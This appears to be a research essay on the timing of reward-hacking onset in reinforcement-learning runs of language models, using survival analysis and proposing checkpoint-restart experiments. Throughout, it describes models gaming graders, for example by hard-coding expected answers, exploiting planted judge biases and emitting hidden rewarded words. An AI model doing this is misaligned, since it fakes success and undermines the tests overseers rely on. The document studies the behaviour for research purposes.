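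| Measure | Simulator | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Loss at the 20th percentile | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The simulator halved the error in the median, but it was barely better at the 20th percentile, which matters more to someone deciding how long training can safely run. The loss at that percentile penalises predicting hacking too late four times as heavily as predicting it too early. The simulator had the higher loss for three of the eight recipes.

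The ten small runs took only about 133 GPU-hours in total. Each run of the larger model took about 49, so five real runs for each of eight recipes would take nearly 2,000.

The simulator leads partly because the test compares medians, and a median from 100 simulated runs is much less noisy than one from five real runs. If medians behaved like averages, even the median of all ten real runs would differ from the median of each group of five by roughly 12%, about half as much as the two groups differ from each other. The simulator's score is therefore close to the best this test allows, and only more real runs per recipe could show how accurate it is.

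### Runs that never reached the threshold

Deng and colleagues record the final training step as the onset for runs that had not begun hacking, which affects their scores as well as their data. Both methods have an error of exactly zero for the recipe with the lower learning rate, where most runs probably never reached the threshold.

Leaving out that recipe raises the average error from 11.3% to 12.9% for the simulator and from 23.5% to 26.9% for the real runs. If the recipe also came last in every ranking, leaving it out would lower the rank correlations to about 0.78 and 0.50. The simulator is still clearly more accurate, but including this one recipe makes both methods look better than they are.

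A prediction that most runs will stay below the threshold until the end may well be correct, but it concerns S(t) at the final step and gives no onset time. The scoring can't distinguish a simulator that predicts hacking one step after training stops from one that predicts none at all. Recording these runs as censored and comparing the predicted and observed survival curves would avoid giving credit for an onset that nobody saw.

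### Batch size, problem order and instructions

Sampling more responses per problem tended to make hacking start earlier, and the order of the problems also affected when it started. Deng and colleagues compared four standard orders: random, easiest first, most prone to hacking first, and least prone to hacking first. They also designed other orders by hand and used the simulator to choose the four most promising for training. On average, hacking began 96.6% later with the selected orders than with the standard ones. Before onset, models trained with the selected orders also wrote correct solutions without hacking 4.7% more often in relative terms.

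The gain over an ordinary random order may be smaller than 96.6%, because the standard group includes the easiest-first order, which led to hacking earlier than many alternatives. But if some runs with the selected orders ended before hacking began, the true delay could be longer than reported.

Researchers often put easy problems first to help a model learn. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hardest problems for later, when correct solutions are rare and offer little competition to a hack. The shift to harder problems would raise the hazard at about the same step in every run, because all ten runs of a recipe use the same order.

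The spread of onsets gives mixed evidence for this explanation. With easy problems first, the median onsets of two groups of five runs differed by 9% on average, compared with 17% and 28% for two random orders. But the medians differed by 45% when the most hack-prone problems came last, which was also a fixed order, so fixing the order doesn't guarantee similar onsets.

Even a short instruction can change the timing. In Prime Intellect's runs with "silver", the word took over at step 64 without a system message, at step 51 with a message allowing the model to optimise for any scoring pattern, and at step 41 with one forbidding it to write about metals. A larger, 3-billion-parameter model also hacked sooner with the ban, at step 53 instead of 66, but didn't hack within 100 steps when it had permission. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals made "silver" more likely despite the word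 "not". These are single runs, so the ban's effect needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

### Why the starting rate doesn't settle the onset

Deng and colleagues found that a model with a higher hacking rate before training can take much longer to reach onset. In the planted-word experiment, more common words generally took over sooner, but that experiment changed only the word and kept the model, prompt and settings the same. Different models or recipes can also differ in how quickly hacking grows once training rewards it, which could explain the apparent contradiction.

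Under logistic growth, an exploit that starts in a share x₀ of responses and grows at rate g per step reaches half of responses after ln((1 − x₀)/x₀)/g steps. Doubling g halves this time, whereas x₀ has only a logarithmic effect, so a rarer exploit can reach half of responses sooner if it grows faster. For example, an exploit that starts in 1% of responses and grows at 0.1 per step takes 46 steps, while one that starts in 0.1% and grows at 0.3 per step takes 23.

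The starting rate can also measure the wrong behaviour. When the flaw is that the grader checks only visible examples, many early responses pass with an ordinary but incorrect solution. Responses that hard-code the expected answers are much rarer at first, but they eventually dominate training. A starting rate that counts both would mostly measure the behaviour that never takes over.

Which problems a model hacks on also matters. The simulator estimates how strongly hacking on each problem spreads to others, and the most influential problems aren't simply those with the most hacks. In a response to the top-ranked problem, the code returned stored answers for three inputs and zero for everything else. A model could learn this trick on one problem and use it on many. Two models with the same average hacking rate could therefore have quite different onsets if only one of them hacks on the influential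 problems.

### Different kinds of flaw

In the CHERRL environment, a judge adds a bonus when a response shows a planted bias. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tests four biases on instruction-following tasks from VerInstruct and medical questions from HealthBench. Six of the eight combinations of bias and task set led to hacking.

| Planted bias | Tasks | Onset | Odds ratio |
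|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 0.53 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 0.57 |
| Three-part format | VerInstruct | 301 | 0.86 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 116 | 1.09 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 91 | 0.91 |
| Friendly tone | HealthBench | 68 | 1.02 |

The odds ratio is the odds that a successful response in the first 60 steps shows the bias, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A ratio of 0.53 means self-praise was less common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones.

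The researchers argue that a bias with a higher ratio should spread sooner because training reinforces it along with the good answers that contain it. The onsets broadly agree, with a rank correlation of −0.83 between ratio and onset. But with only six runs, a correlation this strong in either direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The correlation also depends heavily on the two self-praise runs, and is only −0.4 among the other four.

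Neither of the remaining combinations, friendly tone on VerInstruct and the format on HealthBench, led to hacking during training. The researchers suspect that these behaviours were too rare in their settings for the model to find in time. They give no odds ratios for these two censored runs, so the correlation uses only runs where the model hacked. The missing ratios would be a valuable test, because values near 1 would show that the odds ratio alone cannot explain when hacking begins.

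Friendly tone had the earliest onset on medical questions and no onset on instruction following, so the same bias can be easy or hard to discover depending on the task. A reassuring final sentence is natural in medical advice but unusual in a response to a formatting request.

The size of the bonus had a limited effect. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset for particular words on HealthBench from step 133 to step 70, but the onset for the format only from step 316 to step 262. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so a larger bonus increases the advantage only to the extent that it outweighs other differences in reward. If the bonus were the only difference in reward within a group, its size would not affect the advantage.

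Flaws also differ in how quickly their exploitation spreads after discovery. With a bonus of 0.5, the share of top-scoring HealthBench responses with the favoured words rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps, which implies a logistic growth rate of about 0.10 per step. The share with the three-part format took 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, a rate of about 0.004. When asked directly for each bias, the starting model produced the format in only 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the others. This difficulty probably slowed the format's spread.

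*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) more directly varied the effort that an exploit takes. A hint gave away the answer, either plainly or as a calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. With the plain hint, the model earned almost the maximum reward within a few training steps. It took progressively longer to exploit hints that needed one, two or three calculation steps, but in every case the reward eventually came close to its maximum.

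### Hard tasks and easy tasks

Prime Intellect also varied the difficulty of the real task, which was to write short texts that met up to nine requirements, such as a fixed number of sentences and no commas. It secretly rewarded the word "silver" as well. The total reward was a weighted average of the scores for the requirements and for the word.

| How the visible score worked | Behaviour of the visible score | Steps until half of responses contain "silver" |
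|---|---|---|
| Must meet every requirement | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest requirement counts | At its maximum from the start | 47 |
| Must meet any one requirement | At its maximum from the start | 51 |
| Average of all requirements | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven requirements | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The word spread faster when the task was impossible or already solved than when the model could still improve. In the first two cases, all responses to a prompt have nearly the same visible score, so the hidden word causes most of the difference in reward within a group. Suppose one response in 16 contains the word, and the visible score and the score for the word have equal weight. If the visible scores are identical, the advantage of the response with the word is 3.9. If they vary independently of the word with a standard deviation of 0.3, it falls to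 about 2.4.

This mechanism can make an apparent safeguard backfire. When Prime Intellect added a rule against the letter "v", the word "silver" spread even more readily, despite containing that letter. The rule made the visible score harder to improve but left the hidden reward unchanged.

The differences between these runs may be partly chance. A seemingly identical run in the test of system messages took 64 steps instead of 58. That six-step gap is larger than the difference between the two tasks that were already solved, but much smaller than the gap between 38 and 77 steps.

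The result for solved tasks appears to conflict with the judge study, in which easy problems prevented hacking altogether. The difference is probably in how the exploits are rewarded. The hidden word raises the score of even a perfect response, so success at the real task does not prevent hacking. In the judge study, an exploit earns the same reward as a correct answer, so it adds little when most answers are already correct. The rigged test function in Deng and colleagues' experiments also substitutes for a correct solution, while the bonus in CHERRL is added to the reward for one.

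Difficulty can also change the starting rate. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five finished models on three puzzles and made the puzzles harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. In most cases, the models hacked more often as difficulty rose. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never used its exploits on standard tasks but used them in 1.8% and 1.2% of cases on harder versions. If models in training behave similarly, hard problems make exploits more common at the start and more valuable once the model finds them.

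In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied programming problems where an exploit replaces honest success. They found hacking in six of ten runs on easy data and all ten on hard data. Doubling the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps changed the result little. A constant hazard fits the easy runs poorly. If six of ten runs had begun to hack within 400 steps at a constant rate, the other four would all stay clean for another 400 steps only about 3% of the time. Either the risk to each run fell during training, or some runs faced little risk throughout.

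## What a hazard curve cannot show, and experiments that can

Onset times alone can't show whether the clean runs that Wong and colleagues trained on easy problems had become safer or had faced little risk from the start. Both explanations can produce the same survival curve, so more runs wouldn't distinguish them.

### Two groups of runs

Suppose half the runs of a recipe have a constant hazard of 0.01 per step and the other half 0.0005. The hazard of the whole set at any step is the average hazard of the runs that have not yet begun reward hacking.

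| Step | High-risk share of clean runs | Pooled hazard | Runs still clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.0053 | 100% |
| 100 | 28% | 0.0031 | 66% |
| 200 | 13% | 0.0017 | 52% |
| 300 | 5% | 0.0010 | 46% |
| 400 | 2% | 0.0007 | 42% |

The pooled hazard falls by a factor of more than seven, even though no run becomes safer. The high-risk runs start hacking first and leave the at-risk set, so the runs that remain are increasingly those that were low-risk from the start.

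*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) gives examples of this effect. Released prisoners are less likely to reoffend the longer they have been free. This decline could mean that people gradually reform, but it would also appear if some prisoners had reformed before release and the others never would, with a constant risk in each group.

Identical runs could also produce exactly the same survival curve, if the hazard of each one fell from 0.0053 to 0.0007 along the path in the table. Running more seeds would make the estimate of that curve more precise, but it would not show which explanation is true.

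### A continuous range of risks

Real runs are unlikely to fall into two neat groups. The standard model of heterogeneity between runs, which statisticians call frailty, multiplies a shared hazard h₀(t) by a factor Z that stays fixed within a run but varies between runs. If Z follows a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance θ, the pooled hazard is

h(t) = h₀(t) / (1 + θH₀(t)),

where H₀(t) is the cumulative hazard of a run with Z = 1. The denominator grows because the average Z among clean runs falls as the riskiest runs leave.

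With a constant h₀, this becomes h₀/(1 + θh₀t), which has the same form as the hazard of a run whose chance of sampling an exploit decays as p₀/(1 + ct). In the earlier example of that decay, 57% of runs were clean at step 400 and 13% at step 10,000. A gamma model with h₀ = 0.00256 and θ = 1.95 gives exactly the same curve, even though it assumes that no run changes during training, while the decay assumes that every run explores less as training goes on.

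Differences between runs can also hide a rising hazard. Vaupel and Yashin describe a population in which 5% of members are immune and the hazard for the rest rises steadily. The pooled hazard rises and then falls, because the immune make up a growing share of those left. Divorce rates also rise and then fall, but Vaupel and Yashin point out that this doesn't prove there is a "seven-year itch" in individual marriages.

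Heterogeneity can even make a useful safeguard look harmful. If a change to the recipe halves the hazard of every run in the two-group example, the pooled hazard is half as high at first. But from about step 235 it is higher than without the safeguard, and by step 400 it is 23% higher, because more of the high-risk runs have not yet started hacking. Randomly assigning runs to the two recipes doesn't prevent this. Comparing survival curves is safer than comparing late hazards, since the share of clean runs is higher with the safeguard at every step.

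### How runs of one recipe could come to differ

Runs that start from different checkpoints can differ in lasting ways, but it is less clear why runs from the same checkpoint would, since they begin with identical weights. In Deng and colleagues' simulator, every run begins in the same state and follows the same rules, so onsets vary only because of what each run samples.

Chance differences early in training can put runs on different paths. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on modular addition with 40 random seeds. They summarised each checkpoint with statistics of its weights, such as their average size, and used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into a few states. Some runs went straight from the first state to the low-error state, while others passed through one or two extra states. Some converged thousands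 of epochs (passes through the training data) before others, and the paths had already separated at the first transition.

By contrast, all 40 runs of a standard image classifier followed a single path. Removing two components that stabilise its training made its runs vary too, so lasting differences depend on the training setup as well as the task. The seeds in this study also changed the initial weights. Reinforcement learning runs from a shared checkpoint start with the same weights, so the study may overstate how far they diverge.

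### Distance from a threshold

In *Understanding the Shape of the Hazard Rate*, Aalen and Gjessing (2001) offer a third explanation for a falling hazard. They model an event as the point at which a randomly moving process first reaches a threshold, so the hazard can fall without lasting differences or a change in the rules over time.

In one of their examples, the process has five positions, and the event occurs when it steps down from position 1. It moves away from the event at a rate of 1.5 and towards it at a rate of 1. The shape of the hazard depends on where it starts:

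- From position 5, the hazard starts at zero and rises.
- From position 3, it rises and then falls.
- From position 1, it falls from the start.

In all three cases, the hazard approaches 0.037 per unit of time. By then the chance of being at each position, given that the event hasn't happened, has stabilized.

For a training run, the position could represent how close the model's behavior is to a working exploit. A model that starts close either begins to hack soon or learns a different way of solving the problems and moves away. The hazard would then fall even if every run started at the same point and followed the same rules.

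The paper applies the idea to heart attacks. The death rate after a heart attack is very high at first and then drops sharply. A frailty model, in which some patients are at much higher risk than others, fits these data well. But the death rate would drop in the same way if every patient began in a critical state and either died or recovered.

A drift model could also explain the results of the judge study by Lyu and colleagues. In that study, doubling a pattern's exposure roughly halved the wait and multiplied the hazard by about five, which earlier suggested a rising baseline hazard. In Aalen and Gjessing's model of steady drift with random noise, doubling the drift halves the average wait and eventually quadruples the hazard. A fourfold increase is within the study's interval of 3 to 17, so the published numbers fit a run drifting towards onset about as well as they fit a Weibull curve.

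### Thresholds and schedules that change the shape

The onset rule can turn a constant hazard into a rising one. Suppose a model finds an exploit by blind search with a hazard of 0.01 per step. Once found, the exploit first appears in 1 of 256 responses, and its odds then grow at a rate of 0.05 per step.

| Recorded event | Average step | Relative spread | Weibull shape with the same spread |
|---|---|---|---|
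| First rewarded exploit | 100 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Exploit in 5% of responses | 152 | 0.66 | 1.6 |
| Exploit in half of responses | 211 | 0.47 | 2.2 |

All three rows describe the same runs. An analyst who recorded only the last event might conclude that the models became steadily more likely to discover the exploit, even though their chance of discovering it never changed.

A learning-rate schedule can make runs appear to become safer as training goes on. Suppose a cosine schedule lowers the learning rate to zero over 400 steps, and the hazard is proportional to the learning rate and starts at 0.005 per step. The first 200 steps account for 82% of the learning rate summed over all steps, so about 56% of runs would begin to hack in the first half, but only 17% of the remaining clean runs would do so in the second. An analyst could easily mistake this decline for shrinking exploration. Putting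 the easiest problems first can instead make runs appear to become more dangerous as training goes on.

### Experiments that separate the explanations

The table shows what five explanations predict for five experiments, assuming that each explanation acts alone.

| Explanation | Restarts from different runs at the same step | Late and early checkpoints of one run | Four times as many responses per step | Where onset times vary most | Hard problems moved 100 steps later |
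|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind search, identical runs | Same risk | Same risk | Wait falls to a quarter | Before the first rewarded exploit | No change |
| Blind search, lasting differences | Different risks, which persist | Same risk | Wait falls to a quarter in each run | Before the first rewarded exploit | No change |
| Shrinking exploration | Same risk | Late ones safer | Earlier onset, and more runs hack | Before the first rewarded exploit | No change |
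| Growth or drift to a threshold | Different risks, which fade | Late ones usually riskier | Little change | Between first exploit and takeover | Little change |
| Problem order sets the hazard | Same risk | Depends on which problems follow | More onsets when the hard problems arrive | Little variation around the hard problems | Onsets move with them |

The first two columns describe the most informative experiment, which evolutionary biologists have already carried out on bacteria.

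### Replaying evolution

In 1988, Richard Lenski's laboratory started twelve identical populations of *E. coli* in a liquid with a little glucose and a lot of citrate. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, but one population gained this ability after about 31,500 generations (Blount, 2011, *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*).

The change might have needed an extremely rare mutation that was equally likely at any time, like an onset under blind search, or earlier mutations in that population might have made the change more likely. National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* explains that only the second explanation predicts that bacteria from late in the experiment would evolve the trait more often than early ones.

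The laboratory had frozen samples every 500 generations, which served the same purpose as saved checkpoints. Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski revived bacteria from different points and let them evolve again in three sets of replays, published in 2008. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 clones from the first 15,000 generations. Later clones evolved the trait significantly more often. By the rule of three, the ancestral result puts the ancestor's chance of evolving the trait below about 1 in 2.8 trillion per cell.

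The abstract of the 2008 paper, quoted in The Panda's Thumb's *Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (2008), dates the first enabling mutation to before generation 20,000. That mutation raised the rate of mutation to citrate use but not the general mutation rate. The equivalent for reward hacking would be a checkpoint that is more likely to discover one exploit but does not explore more in general.

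The original experiment shows how a restart can mislead. In January 2003, the flask with this population turned unusually cloudy. The researchers suspected contamination, discarded the culture and restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. Within three weeks it was cloudy again. Weak citrate users had already appeared before generation 31,500, so this was not an independent discovery. Similarly, a model checkpoint can already produce the exploit at a rate below the onset threshold. Researchers need to sample each checkpoint heavily for the exploit before treating restarts from it as new searches.

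Biologists still dispute how much the population's history mattered. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, a reply in that debate, reports that several citrate users arose independently within 12 to 100 generations when citrate was the only carbon source. Much of the original delay may therefore have come from weak selection. A restart experiment on reward hacking should keep the original reward, or it will mix the effect of the checkpoint with the effect of stronger incentives.

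### Restarting clean training runs

In *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (2018), Blount, Lenski and Losos distinguish replays that begin from identical populations from those that begin from populations with different histories. A restart experiment on training runs can combine the two. Restarting one checkpoint with several new seeds shows how much onset varies by chance, and restarting checkpoints from several runs shows how much it depends on earlier training.

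Suppose researchers take runs that are clean at step 200, restart each with two new seeds, and train for another 200 steps. About 20% of the restarts would begin to hack in the two-group example, and the same share would if all runs were identical and their hazard fell along the pooled curve. Researchers could distinguish these cases by comparing the two restarts of each run. If one hacks, the other also hacks 54% of the time when runs have lasting differences, but only 20% of the time when they are identical.

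A second test restarts the same runs, all clean at step 200, from both step 50 and step 200. If the runs have lasting differences in risk, 12% of restarts from either point would begin to hack within 100 steps, because most of these runs were safe all along. If the hazard instead falls in every run, restarts from step 50 would return to a riskier stage, and 27% of them would begin to hack within 100 steps. Detecting this difference with 80% power takes about 110 restarts from each point, or more if restarts from the same run behave alike. At 100 steps each, those 220 restarts take as much training as 55 full runs of 400 steps.

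The pair test needs enough high-risk runs to work. They make up 38% of the clean runs at step 50 but only 13% at step 200, when ten clean runs chosen at random would include no high-risk runs about a quarter of the time. Researchers should therefore save early checkpoints from every run, since they can't know in advance which ones will hack.

Paired restarts could also behave alike because of temporary differences between runs, as in Aalen and Gjessing's model, where both restarts begin at the same distance from the threshold. That similarity should fade as training continues. If the same runs produce risky restarts at both step 50 and step 150, the differences between runs are more likely to last.

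Each restart should restore the optimiser's stored averages and its place in the learning-rate schedule, so that only the seed changes. Using the same set of new seeds for every checkpoint also helps, because if a data order is risky from every checkpoint, the risk comes from the order of the problems and not from the weights.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that experiments of this size are feasible. In its largest task, the researchers started reinforcement learning from each of 37 saved checkpoints, using four seeds with real rewards and eight with random ones, for a total of 444 runs of 500 steps. They reused the same seeds and evaluation problems across checkpoints. The study measured what models could already do, not hacking, but its design would suit a study of hacking.

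### More responses per step

Under blind search, the average wait for discovery is inversely proportional to the number of responses per step. Growth after discovery depends much less on that number. The table shows the average onset in steps if each response has a 1-in-100,000 chance of being a rewarded exploit and growth takes 110 steps.

| Responses per step | Search only | Growth only | Search, then growth |
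|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 391 | 110 | 501 |
| 512 | 195 | 110 | 305 |
| 1,024 | 98 | 110 | 208 |

If search comes first and growth follows, plotting the average onset against one divided by the number of responses gives a straight line. The value where the line meets the vertical axis estimates the growth time.

A fourfold change is much more useful than a doubling. With ten uncensored runs at each setting, blind search predicts a difference of about three standard errors for a fourfold change, but only one and a half for a doubling.

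Deng and colleagues found earlier onsets with more responses per problem, but this could reflect faster search or faster growth, because larger groups also change a rare exploit's advantage. Adding problems per step while keeping the group size fixed would be a cleaner test. It still wouldn't reveal lasting differences between runs, since the wait would shrink by the same factor in high-risk and low-risk runs.

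### Two events instead of one

Recording the first rewarded exploit and the takeover separately splits each onset time into the wait for the first exploit and the time from there to takeover. If the wait varies as widely as a memoryless process would and the time to takeover is nearly constant, search accounts for the spread. If the first exploit comes within a few steps in every run and the time to takeover varies, how the exploit grows explains the spread. Runs with a first exploit but no takeover are also informative, and researchers should keep them as censored records for the second event.

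In the citrate experiment, weak citrate users appeared before generation 31,500, but the population didn't expand until after generation 33,000, when extra copies of the relevant genes had made them much better at using citrate. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) argue in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that the innovation was also delayed until competition from other bacteria subsided. An exploit could face a similar delay while honest solutions are still improving quickly.

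### Moving the schedule

Researchers can test for schedule effects by moving the hard problems 100 steps later in a new set of runs, or by training with a constant learning rate. If the learning rate schedule causes a late fall in the hazard, the fall should disappear when the rate is constant.

A sharper version of this experiment uses checkpoints. A model saved at step 50 can continue with the learning rate and problems normally used at step 200, and a model saved at step 200 can continue with those from step 50. The two sets of restarts will swap hazards if the hazard depends on the schedule, but not if it depends on the model's own development.

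### Has anyone restarted hacking runs?

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have restarted clean runs with new seeds to compare their hacking onsets. In the closest study, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for signs of hacking before it became common. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems with incomplete tests that three exploits could fool.

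At each checkpoint, the model received the same set of solutions and was asked whether each one solves the task, whether a limited test would accept it, and whether there is a trick that explains why. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The combined score, called PRIME after the paper's title, is the share of hacked solutions for which all three answers scored at least 4.

The three abilities appeared near steps 27, 47 and 103. The combined score passed 0.35 near step 124. Hacking reached a quarter of responses near step 164 and stayed at that level for a second evaluation.

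The score also helped predict later hacking in ways the current hacking rate could not. The researchers took 200 checkpoints from before onset and compared those where fewer than 5% of responses were hacks. Twenty steps later, the average hacking rate was 5% for checkpoints with low scores and 37% for those with high scores. Two models that rarely hack can therefore be at very different distances from onset, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that runs are identical and find hacks by blind search.

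This comparison doesn't hold the training step fixed. A checkpoint from step 140 would tend to have both a higher score and less time left before onset than one from step 60, even if all runs developed in the same way. The result supports the idea that runs progress gradually towards onset, but it doesn't show that they differ in lasting ways.

Beigi and colleagues copied one checkpoint and continued training it in several ways, but they chose step 180, when about 40% of responses were already hacks, and changed the reward instead of the seed. In one branch, 80 steps with a complete set of tests cut hacking to 3%, while the PRIME score barely moved. After the flawed tests were restored, hacking returned to a quarter of responses in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

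Starting at 3% instead of near zero explains only part of this speed. Between steps 164 and 180 of the original training, hacking rose from 25% to about 40%, which implies a logistic growth rate of roughly 0.04 per step. At that rate, going from 3% to 25% would take about 55 steps. The model relearned the exploit more than twice as fast, so its recent hacking rate understated how close it was to hacking again.

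The PRIME score would be more informative in a restart experiment. Researchers could measure it at step 100 in a set of clean runs, restart each run from that step with several new seeds, and check whether higher scores are followed by earlier onsets. If the runs are identical and the search is blind, scores measured at the same step should have no relationship to onset.
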